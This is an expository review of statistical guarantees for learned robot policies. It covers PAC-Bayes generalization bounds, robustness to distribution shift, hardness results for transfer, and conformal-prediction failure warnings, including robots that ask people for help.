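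A designer without a human expert can split the training environments in two and train the prior on one part. The proof allows this because the prior only has to be independent of the environments used to compute the bound. Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, did this for a simulated drone and a simulated four-legged robot on rough ground. Their policies picked short, ready-made movements from a library instead of controlling each motor. The networks had thousands of weights, but after training the prior, Veer and Majumdar drew a finite number of policies from it and adjusted only the probability of each. The resulting guarantees were between 75% and 80%.

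Dividing the data is wasteful when there is little of it. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models and Real-World Data* (Agarwal, Veer and colleagues, 2021) instead makes the prior from artificial environments. For mugs, the generator produced hollow cylinders. The team generated 50 sets of 50 artificial environments, trained one policy on each set, and gave the 50 policies equal prior probability. They then needed the realistic environments only to decide how much weight each policy should get. The theorem holds even if the generator is inaccurate, although inaccuracy makes the prior worse.

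With the same 500 mugs Ren and colleagues used, the guarantee rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, and a real arm succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. For a simulated drone, the bound on average cost fell from 29.8% under Veer and Majumdar's method to 20.9% with 980 courses, and from 21.5% to 16.8% with 4,480. The best of these results came from a generator that put 30 obstacles in each artificial course, although the courses the drone would face had only 23.

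The 16.8% bound applies to the drone's average cost, which is the share of a course's 12 movements that it didn't complete before crashing. A drone that crashed in every course after ten movements would have an average cost of 16.7% and satisfy the bound. The bound therefore doesn't support Agarwal and colleagues' interpretation that the drone is guaranteed to get through at least 83% of new courses. They would need a cost function that counts crashes to guarantee this.

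### Fresh environments instead

A designer could also train on some of the environments and test on the rest, using the binomial bound. In the obstacle experiment, this would often have given a slightly tighter bound. The robot trained on 500 courses failed in 8.4% of new ones. If it had failed at that rate in 500 fresh courses, the binomial bound on its failure rate would have been 11.7%, with 99% confidence. The PAC-Bayes bound from training on all 1,000 courses was 12.1%.

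With only 100 courses, PAC-Bayes gave a lower limit, 17.8%, than the 21.5% that four failures in 50 test courses would have given. But the training set was unusually easy, which lowered the PAC-Bayes limit. With a typical set, the test would probably have given the lower limit here too.

Setting courses aside barely hurt performance in this experiment because the robot learned so little from additional ones. A large network that keeps improving with more data would lose more from the split, which would strengthen the case for PAC-Bayes. The two approaches overlap when a designer trains the prior on half of the environments and then leaves it unchanged. The KL divergence is then zero, and the PAC-Bayes bound is essentially a test on the other half, with a slightly larger margin than the binomial bound requires. The theorem is useful because it lets the designer keep learning from the second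 half and still get a guarantee from it.

### A bound for the steps within a run

Zitouni and colleagues developed a PAC-Bayes bound for a different problem. Their algorithm, PB-SAC, builds on Soft Actor-Critic, a popular reinforcement learning method that trains a critic alongside the policy. PB-SAC regularly calculates a lower bound on the policy's expected reward and adjusts the policy to raise that bound.

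Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and R, and a reward k steps in the future counts for γᵏ of its value. From T recorded runs of H steps each, the bound is the estimated total reward minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2\,(1-\gamma^{2H})}{T\,(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau\left(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The new quantity, the mixing time τ, is the number of steps after which the robot's situation no longer depends noticeably on where it started. When the mixing time is longer, the steps in a run repeat more of the same information, so the margin has to be larger.

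For example, suppose R = 1, γ = 0.99, the KL divergence is 10, δ = 0.01, and there are 1,000 long runs. The margin is then 0.9 if τ = 1 and 8.7 if τ = 100. The highest possible total reward is 100, so either bound would be informative. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for this problem were much weaker because the data they required grew as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million here. The new bound reduces that factor to 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

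Nobody knows the mixing time of a complicated robot, so Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades. An estimate that is too high only loosens the bound, but one that is 100 times too low makes the margin ten times too small, and the certificate may then be false. They reduce this risk by checking several signals and keeping the largest estimate so far, but nothing guarantees that this estimate is high enough, and the stated confidence level depends on that.

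In tests on four simulated bodies that learn to run or hop, PB-SAC earned about as much reward as ordinary Soft Actor-Critic, and its bounds tightened during training. For the two-legged HalfCheetah, the bound became informative within 100,000 steps.

The paper's title includes the phrase "generalizable policies", but its theorem assumes that every run comes from one decision process, with the same physics, rewards and distribution of starting positions. The guarantee therefore covers new runs with the same simulated body, but not a new body or a new building. Counting the building as part of the robot's starting state wouldn't extend the guarantee, because a building doesn't change during a run. The robot's state would always depend on where it started, so the mixing time within a run would be infinite. Treating each complete run as a single data point solves this problem, but that is the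 same approach as PAC-Bayes control.

Other recent bounds have the same limited scope. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, use sampled runs to bound how often a policy breaks a safety rule. For a simulated four-legged robot, their bounds were 9% and 18%, compared with 20% and 45% after standard training. They note that such bounds tend to be loose in practice, partly because conditions change between training and deployment.

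### What an average leaves open

Even a bound that covers new buildings may not limit the failure rate in one kind of building. Suppose the average failure rate is at most B, and homes with glass doors make up a share w of homes drawn from D. If every failure happened in those homes, their failure rate could be as high as B/w. If one home in ten has glass doors, the 12.1% bound from 1,000 courses gives a limit of 121%, which is vacuous.

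A designer can calculate a separate bound for homes with glass doors, but someone must first suspect that glass doors are a problem, and the calculation requires roughly as many of those homes as the original bound required of all kinds. The bound also averages over policies, so a policy rarely drawn from P could perform much worse than the rest.

Some methods bound quantities other than average cost. Schnitzer and colleagues, for example, bound the share of environments that meet a standard. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents several classes of algorithms for the same setting as PAC-Bayes control, in which an agent trains in some environments and has to act safely in others from the same distribution. The algorithms' probabilistic guarantees cover various definitions of safety, so a user can choose one that suits the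 task. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) combines a PAC-Bayes bound with worst-case safety inside each environment. All of these guarantees assume that new environments come from the training distribution, but a robust version of PAC-Bayes control relaxes this assumption.

The guaranteed success rates are also modest. Majumdar told Princeton Engineering that they ranged from about 80% to 95%, depending on the task, but that "95% probably isn't good enough" for a drone in a real environment. By the break-even formula, a 95% success rate is worthwhile only if a failure does less than 19 times as much harm as a success does good. That could be true for a robot lifting mugs, but it is unlikely to be true for a drone flying near people.

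Hongkai Dai, a scientist at the Toyota Research Institute who wasn't involved in the work, told Princeton Engineering that such guarantees are "paramount" for self-driving cars and drones, because no training set can cover every situation. PAC-Bayes bounds are far from meeting this need. In the example with 50 candidates, guaranteeing at most one failure in a million would take about 17.5 million training environments without a single failure. An ordinary test at the same confidence level would take 4.6 million environments.

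## When deployment differs from training

Even 17.5 million training environments can't show how a drone handles glass doors if none contains a glass door. A policy that stops at glass and a policy that flies into it can then have the same training cost and the same bound of, say, 12%. In a block of flats where every living room has a glass door, the second policy could still crash every time.

The binomial bound from test runs has the same weakness. Both bounds limit the failure rate under D, but the drone's failure rate in use depends on D′, the distribution of environments where it is deployed.

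*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies differences between training and deployment by which part of the system changes. The robot may start in a different place, obstacles that stood still in training may move, the reward may change, or the sensors may register the same scene differently. The policy can also change, for instance when engineers round the network's outputs.

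A policy that appears safe in training can prove unsafe when conditions change. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used a simulator of diabetes patients to test eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits. Policies that met the limits during training often broke them with new patients.

The most direct remedy is to collect evidence from D′ itself. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. Its theorem allows any new distribution of problems but requires a sample of them with scored answers. Training didn't use that sample, so it works like an ordinary test. A drone maker would have to fly the drone in the new homes, or in accurate simulations of them, to get any guarantee there.

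### A limit on how far the distribution moves

Majumdar and colleagues need no samples from D′. They assume instead that it is close to D, with KL(D′‖D) ≤ B for some known number B. Their proof reuses the inequality that replaced the prior with the posterior in the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, this time for distributions over environments. It is called the Donsker-Varadhan inequality:

$$C_{D'}(P) \;\le\; B + \ln \mathbb{E}_{E\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P}\big[e^{C(\pi;E)}\big].$$

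Apart from B, the right-hand side involves only the old distribution, so the training environments provide evidence about it. Since the cost C lies between 0 and 1, e^C lies between 1 and e. Subtracting 1 and dividing by e − 1 gives a new cost between 0 and 1, to which the ordinary bound applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior P therefore satisfies

$$C_{D'}(P) \;\le\; B + \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P}\big[e^{C(\pi;E_i)}\big] + (e-1)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt N}{\delta}}{2N}}\right).$$

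If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the formula simplifies. When the failure rate under D is at most c, the failure rate under D′ is at most B + ln(1 + (e − 1)c). With c = 7% and B = 0.0819, the limit under D′ is 19.5%.

Suppose 10% of training homes have glass doors and the deployment homes differ only in how common such doors are. B = 0.0819 allows the share to rise to 24%. The bound covers the worst case, in which the whole shift is toward environments where the policy fails.

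### Larger obstacles

Majumdar and colleagues tested the robust bound on their simulated wheeled robot by changing the size of the obstacles. All obstacles in a course had the same radius, between 0.1 and 1.1 metres. Small radii were more likely in the training distribution, while all radii were equally likely in the test distribution. The change raised the average radius by 11 centimetres, or about 41% of the robot's radius. An exact formula for the divergence between the two distributions gives B = 0.0819.

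The table compares this robot with one that trained on the test distribution directly. All figures are failure rates on the test distribution.

| Training courses | Robust bound | Measured | Bound after direct training | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.6% | 8.1% | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 8.0% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| 5,000 | 19.7% | 8.2% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| 10,000 | 18.5% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 8.3% |

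With 5,000 training courses, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3% and the measured rate was 91.8%. The ordinary bound on failures under the training distribution was 7.0%. That bound probably would not have held on the courses with larger obstacles, since even the robot trained for robustness failed in 8.2% of them.

Training on smaller obstacles hardly affected how well the robot drove, but it weakened the guarantee. More data can't fully make up for this, because B doesn't shrink as N grows. By the formula, the limit would still be about 17% even with unlimited training courses. However, the guarantee covers every distribution within B of the training distribution, not just the one tested.

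### Who can know B

The experimenters could calculate B because they had defined both distributions. A company that trains a drone in simulation and sells it to households has no formula for the distribution of its customers' homes. It could try to estimate B from a sample of homes, but testing the drone on that sample would probably give a tighter bound.

Situations that never occur in training are a harder problem. If a kind of home has a share w in training and w′ in deployment, the KL divergence includes the term w′ ln(w′/w), which grows without limit as w approaches zero. So if glass doors never occur under D but occur in one deployment home in a million, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Yet if nothing else changed, the true failure rate could rise by at most one in a million.

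Other measures of distance avoid this problem. One is the share ε of deployment homes that don't follow the training distribution. The failure rate can rise by at most ε, whatever happens in those homes. Another is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much the old environments would have to change to become the new ones, so it can stay small when obstacles are slightly larger than any in training. But using either measure still requires someone to know its value.

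Changing the policy can also cause a shift, because the new policy takes the robot to different states. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) therefore adds a margin to a conformal threshold each time the policy changes.

### Disturbances within a known limit

Engineers who know little about D′ as a whole may still know a good deal about one part of it, such as the maximum force of wind on a drone. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer, 2021) combines such a limit with a PAC-Bayes bound for the obstacles.

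Like Veer and Majumdar's earlier policies, theirs choose among ready-made movements. For each movement, a program calculates a funnel, a region certain to contain the robot under any disturbance up to the limit. One movement may follow another only if the end of the first funnel fits inside the start of the second. Training counts a collision whenever a funnel touches an obstacle, even if the robot would have missed it. The robot stays inside its funnels, so its real cost can't exceed the cost calculated from them, and a bound on the calculated cost also holds for the real one.

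The experiments used a simulated car weaving through slower traffic on a five-lane highway and a simulated drone flying among 50 obstacles. They measured failure as the share of movements that the vehicle didn't complete before a collision. Each bound used 4,000 training environments and holds with 99% confidence.

| Vehicle | Bound | Measured, no disturbances | Measured, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
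| Car, trained with funnels | 16.2% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Car, trained without funnels | 16.7% | 15.8% | 17.4% |
| Drone, trained with funnels | 19.7% | 15.7% | 19.0% |

Disturbances pushed the car's cost above its bound when funnels weren't used, but the car and the drone both stayed within their bounds with funnels. The drone came close to its bound even though the disturbances were weak, with an acceleration of at most 0.1 metres per second squared, about 1% of gravity.

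Wind could move the drone enough to change its depth images, and the policy might then choose a different movement than it would in still air. Gurgen and colleagues argue informally that this matters little because the funnels keep the drone near its planned path. Their simulations support this, but the proof doesn't cover it. The obstacles still have to come from the training distribution.

### Similar buildings with a hidden common route

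The KL divergence compares how often environments occur, but the environments themselves can also be compared. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove that similarity between environments is not always enough for generalization. Even if buildings are alike and one policy works well in all of them, it can be practically impossible for a robot to find that policy by training in some of them.

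They consider environments with the same states and actions, where a run lasts H steps and earns a total reward of at most 1. Between any two environments, the reward for an action differs by at most ξᵣ, and the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most ξₜ. An older result, the simulation lemma, limits how much a policy's expected total reward V can then differ:

$$|V_1(\pi) - V_2(\pi)| \;\le\; H\,(\xi_r + \xi_t).$$

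If a run has 100 steps and the rewards differ by 0.0001 per step, the totals differ by at most 0.01, so a policy that is good in one environment is good in all of them. If the rewards differ by 0.01 per step, the totals can differ by 1, which is the entire reward, so the lemma gives no useful bound.

Weak Proximity adds a second requirement to this similarity. There must be one policy π* that, from the starting state s₀, comes within α of the best possible reward in every environment M:

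$$V_M^{s_0}(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} V_M^{s_0}(\pi') - \alpha.$$

Malik and colleagues construct a case where α is zero and actions have the same results everywhere, but the number of trials needed to find a policy within 1/4 of the best average reward grows exponentially with H. The case is a branching tree, like a set of buildings where a robot turns left or right at each of H junctions and never turns back.

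1. One secret route earns the full reward of 1, and it is the same route in every building.
2. Halfway along, the corridors have split into 2^(H/2 − 1) separate wings. Every wing without the secret route contains another route that earns 1. This route has the same position in all those wings of a building, but its position differs between buildings.
3. Any single building is easy. The robot picks a wing, searches for the point where rewards begin, and follows them to the end.
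4. The route it finds this way is nearly worthless in other buildings, with an average reward of at most 2/H. Only the secret route works everywhere, and nothing outside its wing gives away where it is.

With 100 junctions, there are about 560 trillion wings to search. The buildings still count as similar, because their rewards differ by only about 1/H per step. The result holds even if the robot can train in unlimited buildings and use a simulator to test any junction without travelling there. Even if it can also practise in the new building, it needs an exponential amount of prior training to learn there much faster than an untrained robot would.

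Strong Proximity is a stricter condition that requires π* to be nearly optimal from every state, not just from the start. The buildings above violate it because once the agent enters a wing without the secret route, the best path from there depends on the building.

Under Strong Proximity, a simple algorithm succeeds if actions also have the same deterministic results in every environment. At each step, it samples many environments, estimates how much reward is still obtainable after each action, and takes the action with the highest average. In the buildings above, these averages would be misleading because every wing seems to offer the full reward, but collecting it takes a different route in each building. Strong Proximity ensures that a single policy can collect nearly all of the reward.

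The algorithm samples (H²/ε²) ln(2H|A|/δ) environments per step, where |A| is the number of actions. This brings it within ε of the best average, apart from errors that grow with α and with the inaccuracy of the reward estimates. For 100 steps, two actions, ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, it samples about 10.6 million environments per step. Malik and colleagues describe this result as several steps removed from practice.

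The hardness theorem concerns the worst case, and the routes that real buildings have in common may be easier to find. But the theorem shows that similar environments with a shared good policy are not enough for a guarantee.

### When no policy suits every building

Some sets of environments have no single policy that works well in all of them. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what training can achieve, using environments whose best actions are opposites. Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors that lock behind it. The goal is behind the left door in half the buildings and behind the right door in the other half, and the robot can't tell which kind of building it is in. A policy made for one building always succeeds there, but a policy for an unknown building succeeds half the time on average, however much training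 it has had.

Without practice in the target environment, no method can guarantee performance close to the best possible in each environment. The most it can generally guarantee is performance close to the best average across environments. Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this when there are finitely many states and actions. The number of training environments it needs grows as 1/ε² and with the logarithm of a measure of how many different policies are available.

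If the robot is allowed to practise in the target environment, earlier training can save it a lot of time. During training, the paper's second algorithm collects a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for most environments. In the new environment, it runs the most promising policy, compares the reward with what that policy should earn, and discards the policy if the two don't match.

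After training, the total reward lost over K practice runs grows roughly as √(CK), where C is the number of environments that make up nearly all of the distribution. Without training, it grows as √(SAHK), for S states, A actions and H steps per run. With 20 kinds of building, 10,000 states, 5 actions and 100 steps, training cuts the loss by a factor of about 500, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the hardest cases, this advantage shrinks to a constant factor over very long practice, because the robot eventually learns more from the building than it could from knowing the distribution. Practice can also be dangerous, since a drone may discover that a policy is wrong only by crashing.

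Ye and colleagues conclude that when large losses are intolerable, it is better to train in an environment close to the target than in a diverse collection. Diverse training doesn't always have this drawback, since the indoor robot trained on four kinds of map nearly matched or beat each specialist on the specialist's own maps. Its laser scans probably gave it enough information to choose well on each kind of map, which the robot at the two doors lacks.

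### From small problems to large ones

Sometimes a policy can provably transfer to problems much larger than any in training. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* considers environments whose rules stay fixed while the starting point changes, so a test may require a much longer path than training did. One example is the children's game of hot and cold on an infinite grid, where the agent learns after each step only whether it has moved closer to the goal.

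The theorem assumes an abstraction, a function that sorts the agent's possible histories into groups and treats all histories in a group as the same. One group might contain all histories that end with the same four steps. Let π^φ be the best policy for the abstracted training problem. Compared with the best policy π* for the test problem, its loss of total reward J in the test is at most

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^\phi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Big[\underbrace{r_{\text{abs}} + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\,p_{\text{abs}}}_{\text{abstraction error}} + \underbrace{r_{\text{shift}} + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\,p_{\text{shift}}}_{\text{shift error}}\Big].$$

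Here r and p are errors in rewards and in transition probabilities, γ is the discount on future rewards, and V_max is the highest possible total reward. The sum's two terms weight the errors by how often π* and π^φ visit each situation in the test. The abstraction error comes from treating different histories as the same. The shift error is the difference between the abstracted training and test problems. If both errors are zero, π^φ is optimal in the test, however far from the goal it starts.

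In the grid game, training runs started within three steps of the goal and test runs up to 50 steps away. A memory of four steps worked best. With one or two steps, the agent often couldn't tell which way the goal lay. Longer memories identified particular places, and the agent had no stored action for places it hadn't seen. The researchers computed the agent's policies by listing the possible histories, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning would find them.

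The theorem requires fixed transitions, rewards and observations, finite sets of observations and actions, and an abstraction that someone supplies. The errors depend on the test problem, so a designer can't calculate the bound without knowing that problem. The theorem therefore explains when transfer works but doesn't guarantee that a robot will work in an unknown building.

A second example has the same difficulty as the glass doors. A sign at the start tells the agent whether to go left or right. An agent trained near the goal succeeds from any distance, but if only one of the two signs had appeared in training, it wouldn't know what to do when it saw the other.

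*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) assumes that tasks differ in their rewards but share the same physics, so every recorded movement provides information about every task. A planner that learns the physics needs the same amount of data however many tasks there are, while a policy that imitates demonstrations needs, in the worst case, data proportional to the number of tasks.

The planner must also be able to score success in a new task. Even then, its advantage is proven only from around H⁴SA/ε tasks. With ten steps (H), 100 states (S), four actions (A) and ε = 0.1, that is 40 million tasks, ignoring constants. Zhang and colleagues analyse where errors come from in their actual robot system, which plans with predicted video, but give no performance guarantee for it.

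### The assumption behind every guarantee

Each of these results assumes some link between known and new environments, because data from known ones can't rule out a surprise in a new one. Suppose a robot's policy will drive it into a hole in the floor of a new building. The training and test data would be the same without the hole, so a guarantee for that building can be valid only if an assumption rules the hole out.

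| Result | Assumed link to known environments | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Test-run and ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds | New environments come from the same distribution | Moving to a different kind of building |
| Bound from scored samples of the new distribution | The samples represent later use | A change after sampling |
| Robust PAC-Bayes bound | The new distribution is within KL divergence B of the old one | Anything that could not occur in training |
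| PAC-Bayes bound with funnels | Same distribution of environments, and disturbances below a limit | A stronger gust of wind |
| Learning under Strong Proximity | Same distribution, actions have the same certain results everywhere, and one policy is nearly optimal from every state | A wrong turn whose best correction depends on the building |
| Transfer through an abstraction | Same rules, and a small summary of the past is enough in both training and test | A sign that never appeared in training |
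| Planning with shared physics | Same physics in every task, and a way to score success in new ones | A slippery floor |

Some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others. A drone can measure the wind speed and land when it exceeds the limit, but an agent can't observe which distribution a new home came from.

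## Failure warnings with a stated error rate

Even in an unfamiliar home, a robot can watch for signs of trouble during a run and slow down, stop or ask for help. How reliable such a warning is depends on how often it is wrong. Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on that error rate by using past errors to set a margin around the next prediction.

### A margin around a pedestrian

Suppose a delivery robot predicts the point where a pedestrian will be one second from now and has to decide how much room to leave around it. The simplest method is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) set out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The engineer trains the predictor on one part of the data and measures its errors on another, because errors on the training data would be misleadingly small.

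1. The engineer records n pedestrians who weren't in the training data, and measures the distance between each one's predicted and actual position.
2. The engineer sorts these n errors from smallest to largest.
3. The engineer chooses α, the acceptable share of misses. The margin is the error in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. The robot draws a circle with that radius around its next prediction and stays out of it.

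With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.6 metres, the robot stays at least 0.6 metres from the predicted point, and the pedestrian will be within 0.6 metres of that point with a probability of at least 95%.

With only ten errors, the formula sets the margin to the 11th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the margin has to be infinite. A finite 95% margin needs at least 19 errors, and with exactly 19 it equals the largest error.

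The method works with any predictor, even a terrible one. Large prediction errors lead to a wide margin, which may force the robot into long detours, but the circle still contains the pedestrian as often as promised.

### Exchangeability

The guarantee assumes that the 99 past errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 values is equally likely. This is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption behind the 90-room test, because i.i.d. values are always exchangeable.

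The proof is short. Rank all 100 errors by size. Since every order is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and the chance that its rank is 95 or lower is 95/100. It has such a rank exactly when it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the past errors, which means that the pedestrian is inside the circle. Ties between errors can only make coverage higher. (Coverage is the probability that the outcome falls within the margin.)

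The assumption doesn't hold if all ninety-nine errors come from one person's walk and the robot then meets someone else. It also doesn't hold if the errors come from dry pavements and the robot then operates on ice, where people move differently.

### Average coverage and the case at hand

The 95% is an average over both the pedestrians in the calibration data (the errors used to set the margin) and the pedestrians the robot meets later. An engineer usually calibrates once and then uses the same margin for months, so an unlucky calibration set matters. With 99 i.i.d. errors, about one set in 40 gives a margin that covers fewer than 90% of new pedestrians. The engineer can guard against this by aiming for higher coverage than required. With 400 errors, for example, aiming for 89% coverage ensures at least 85% with 99% confidence.

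Coverage can also differ between kinds of pedestrian. If 90% of pedestrians are adults and the margin always covers them, it can fail to cover half of the children and still reach 95% coverage overall. The engineer can calibrate separately for children, but only if the robot can recognise a child.

### Errors over a whole run

A robot makes many predictions in one run, so even with 95% coverage at each step, coverage over the whole run can be much lower. Over 20 steps, if the misses are independent, only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of runs have no miss. If no run has more than one miss, every run could contain one, because 20 × 5% is 100%.

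*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) solves this by dividing the allowed miss rate among the steps. To cover 20 steps with 95% probability, it allows a miss rate of 0.25% at each. With 2,000 calibration runs, the margin for a step is the 1,996th smallest prediction error at that step. A planner looks for a route that stays outside all the margins, follows it for one step and plans again.

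In simulated scenes with three pedestrians, all the predictions made at the start stayed within their margins in 498 of 500 test runs (99.6%). The required rate was 95%, so the margins were wider than necessary. Adding up the error rates assumes the worst case, in which no two misses happen in the same run, but a person who surprises the robot at one step will probably surprise it at the next one too.

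They also simulated a car at a junction with four pedestrians. The car came too close to someone in one of 100 runs, which Lindemann and colleagues take as confirmation of their theorem. The result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment. Each run had 60 steps, and they divided the 5% among only 30 because they had too little calibration data. They also let the planner violate a margin, with a penalty, when it would otherwise have had no route.

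A less wasteful approach is to record only the largest error in each calibration run, so that each run counts as one data point, as in PAC-Bayes control. With 95% probability, the 95th smallest of 99 such values is at least as large as every error in a new run, regardless of how the errors within a run are related.

Some recent guarantees still concern an average over steps. Du, Kim and Lyu (2026), in *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation*, train a network to draw ellipses around obstacles, and bound the share of obstacle points that the ellipses miss, averaged over a trial. Even if this average is low, the ellipses can miss a whole obstacle for a few consecutive steps, which may be long enough for the robot to hit it.

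### Predicting a drone's crashes

A warning can also predict failure directly. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict from a drone's last four depth images whether its obstacle-avoidance policy was about to crash it. If the network predicted a crash, the drone stopped and landed. The method works with any policy, since it needs only examples of the policy succeeding and failing.

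The guarantee on the warnings' error rate comes from a PAC-Bayes bound, with 10,000 simulated environments used for the prior and another 10,000 for the bound. A conformal prediction guarantee tightens faster as data accumulate, but in its basic form it holds only on average over calibration sets. The PAC-Bayes bound was chosen because it holds with high probability for the single set available.

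The tests used policies chosen because they crash often. In one setting the obstacles were placed randomly, and in the other some obstacles were hidden behind others. The error rates below count both missed crashes and false alarms.

| Setting | Crash rate without warnings | Bound on prediction errors | Error rate in simulation | Errors in real flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
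| Hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |

All three errors in the real flights were false alarms. The team could check this by repeating each interrupted flight without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed. The predictor warned of all 11 crashes, but one that misses 24% of crashes would still have a 5% chance of catching 11 in a row.

A predictor can satisfy a bound on total errors and still give poor warnings. With random obstacles, the 12.8% bound would hold even if the predictor missed half of all crashes and never gave a false alarm. The problem gets worse when crashes are rare. Farid and colleagues construct an example in which one run in eight crashes and the predictor with the fewest errors never gives a warning. They therefore derive separate bounds for the share of crashes missed and the share of safe runs interrupted, and let the designer decide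 how much worse a missed crash is than a false alarm.

Bounding the share of missed crashes requires examples of crashes, which can be expensive to collect on real hardware. Agia describes Sentinel, a monitor for learned robot policies that needs no failure data. It detects erratic behaviour, where the policy's successive plans are inconsistent, and uses a vision-language model to detect when the robot has stopped making progress on its task. Successful runs are enough to limit how often such a monitor gives a false alarm, but they can't show how many failures it will miss, because a failure may look just like a success until it is too late.

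### Robots that ask for help

A robot that is unsure what to do can also ask a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to robots that take spoken or written instructions, which can be ambiguous. For example, someone might ask a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to list four possible next actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gets the model's confidence in each option. These confidence scores can be badly wrong, so KnowNo calibrates them on 400 scenarios where the right option is known. The error for each scenario is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. KnowNo then keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus the conformal margin. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise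 it asks a person to choose.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the step where the model's confidence in the right answer was lowest, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, and the model had information about only some of them. The target success rate was 75%. The robot chose the right plan in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%, compared with 41% and 38% when it couldn't ask for help. But it asked at least once in 92% of trials.

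In an office kitchen, where the target was 85%, a mobile robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can physically carry out the plan, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the person answers correctly. The first assumption evidently failed in some trials.

Ren and colleagues also tested KnowNo with a worse predictor, replacing its main language model with GPT-3.5, which had a bias towards the last two options on the list. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the rate of asking for help rose from 67% to 86%.

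### Calibration for a changed environment

A margin calibrated in light traffic may be too small in heavy traffic. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) address this for changes that a robot can measure. They train a generative model to produce artificial prediction errors for a given condition, such as traffic density. During a run, the robot measures the condition, generates matching errors, and uses them to calibrate the margin. It then widens the margin to allow for the difference between artificial and real errors.

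They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The obstacles' paths drifted further sideways in each successive environment, for ten environments in total. The robot estimated the drift from the obstacles' sideways speed. The generative model had trained on five of the environments and interpolated for the others.

The target was 90% coverage. When the robot planned its whole route at the start, it often violated the safety distance with fixed calibration data, and sometimes did with artificial errors but no extra margin. With the extra margin, it met the target and was almost perfectly safe in all ten environments. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when coverage was poor, because the robot could correct for a bad prediction in time.

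The extra margin has the same weakness as B in robust PAC-Bayes control, because someone has to know how large the mismatch can be. Rahaman and colleagues estimate this from a sample of real errors or, without one, from the most similar known conditions. The estimate is reasonable when the drift is between two known values, but it would be much less reliable for a kind of change the robot doesn't measure.

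### When the robot's own actions change the errors

All of these planning methods assume that the robot doesn't affect the people whose movements it predicts. But a pedestrian may walk straight on in front of a slow car and step back from a fast one. Suppose an engineer calibrates the predictor while the car drives cautiously, finds small errors, and reduces the safety margin. The car now drives closer to people, who react more strongly, so the errors measured earlier no longer apply. Recalibrating on new data changes the margin, and so changes the car's driving again.

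Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) propose a way out of this circle in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. The car starts with a margin large enough to be safe and reduces it in rounds. In each round it drives many times with its current policy π_j, and the engineer computes the conformal margin q_j from the largest error in each run. This margin is valid for the current policy. The margin for the next policy is

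$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert,$$

where the added term is the most that the change of policy could alter other people's paths. The constant β limits how strongly they react to a given change in the car's actions.

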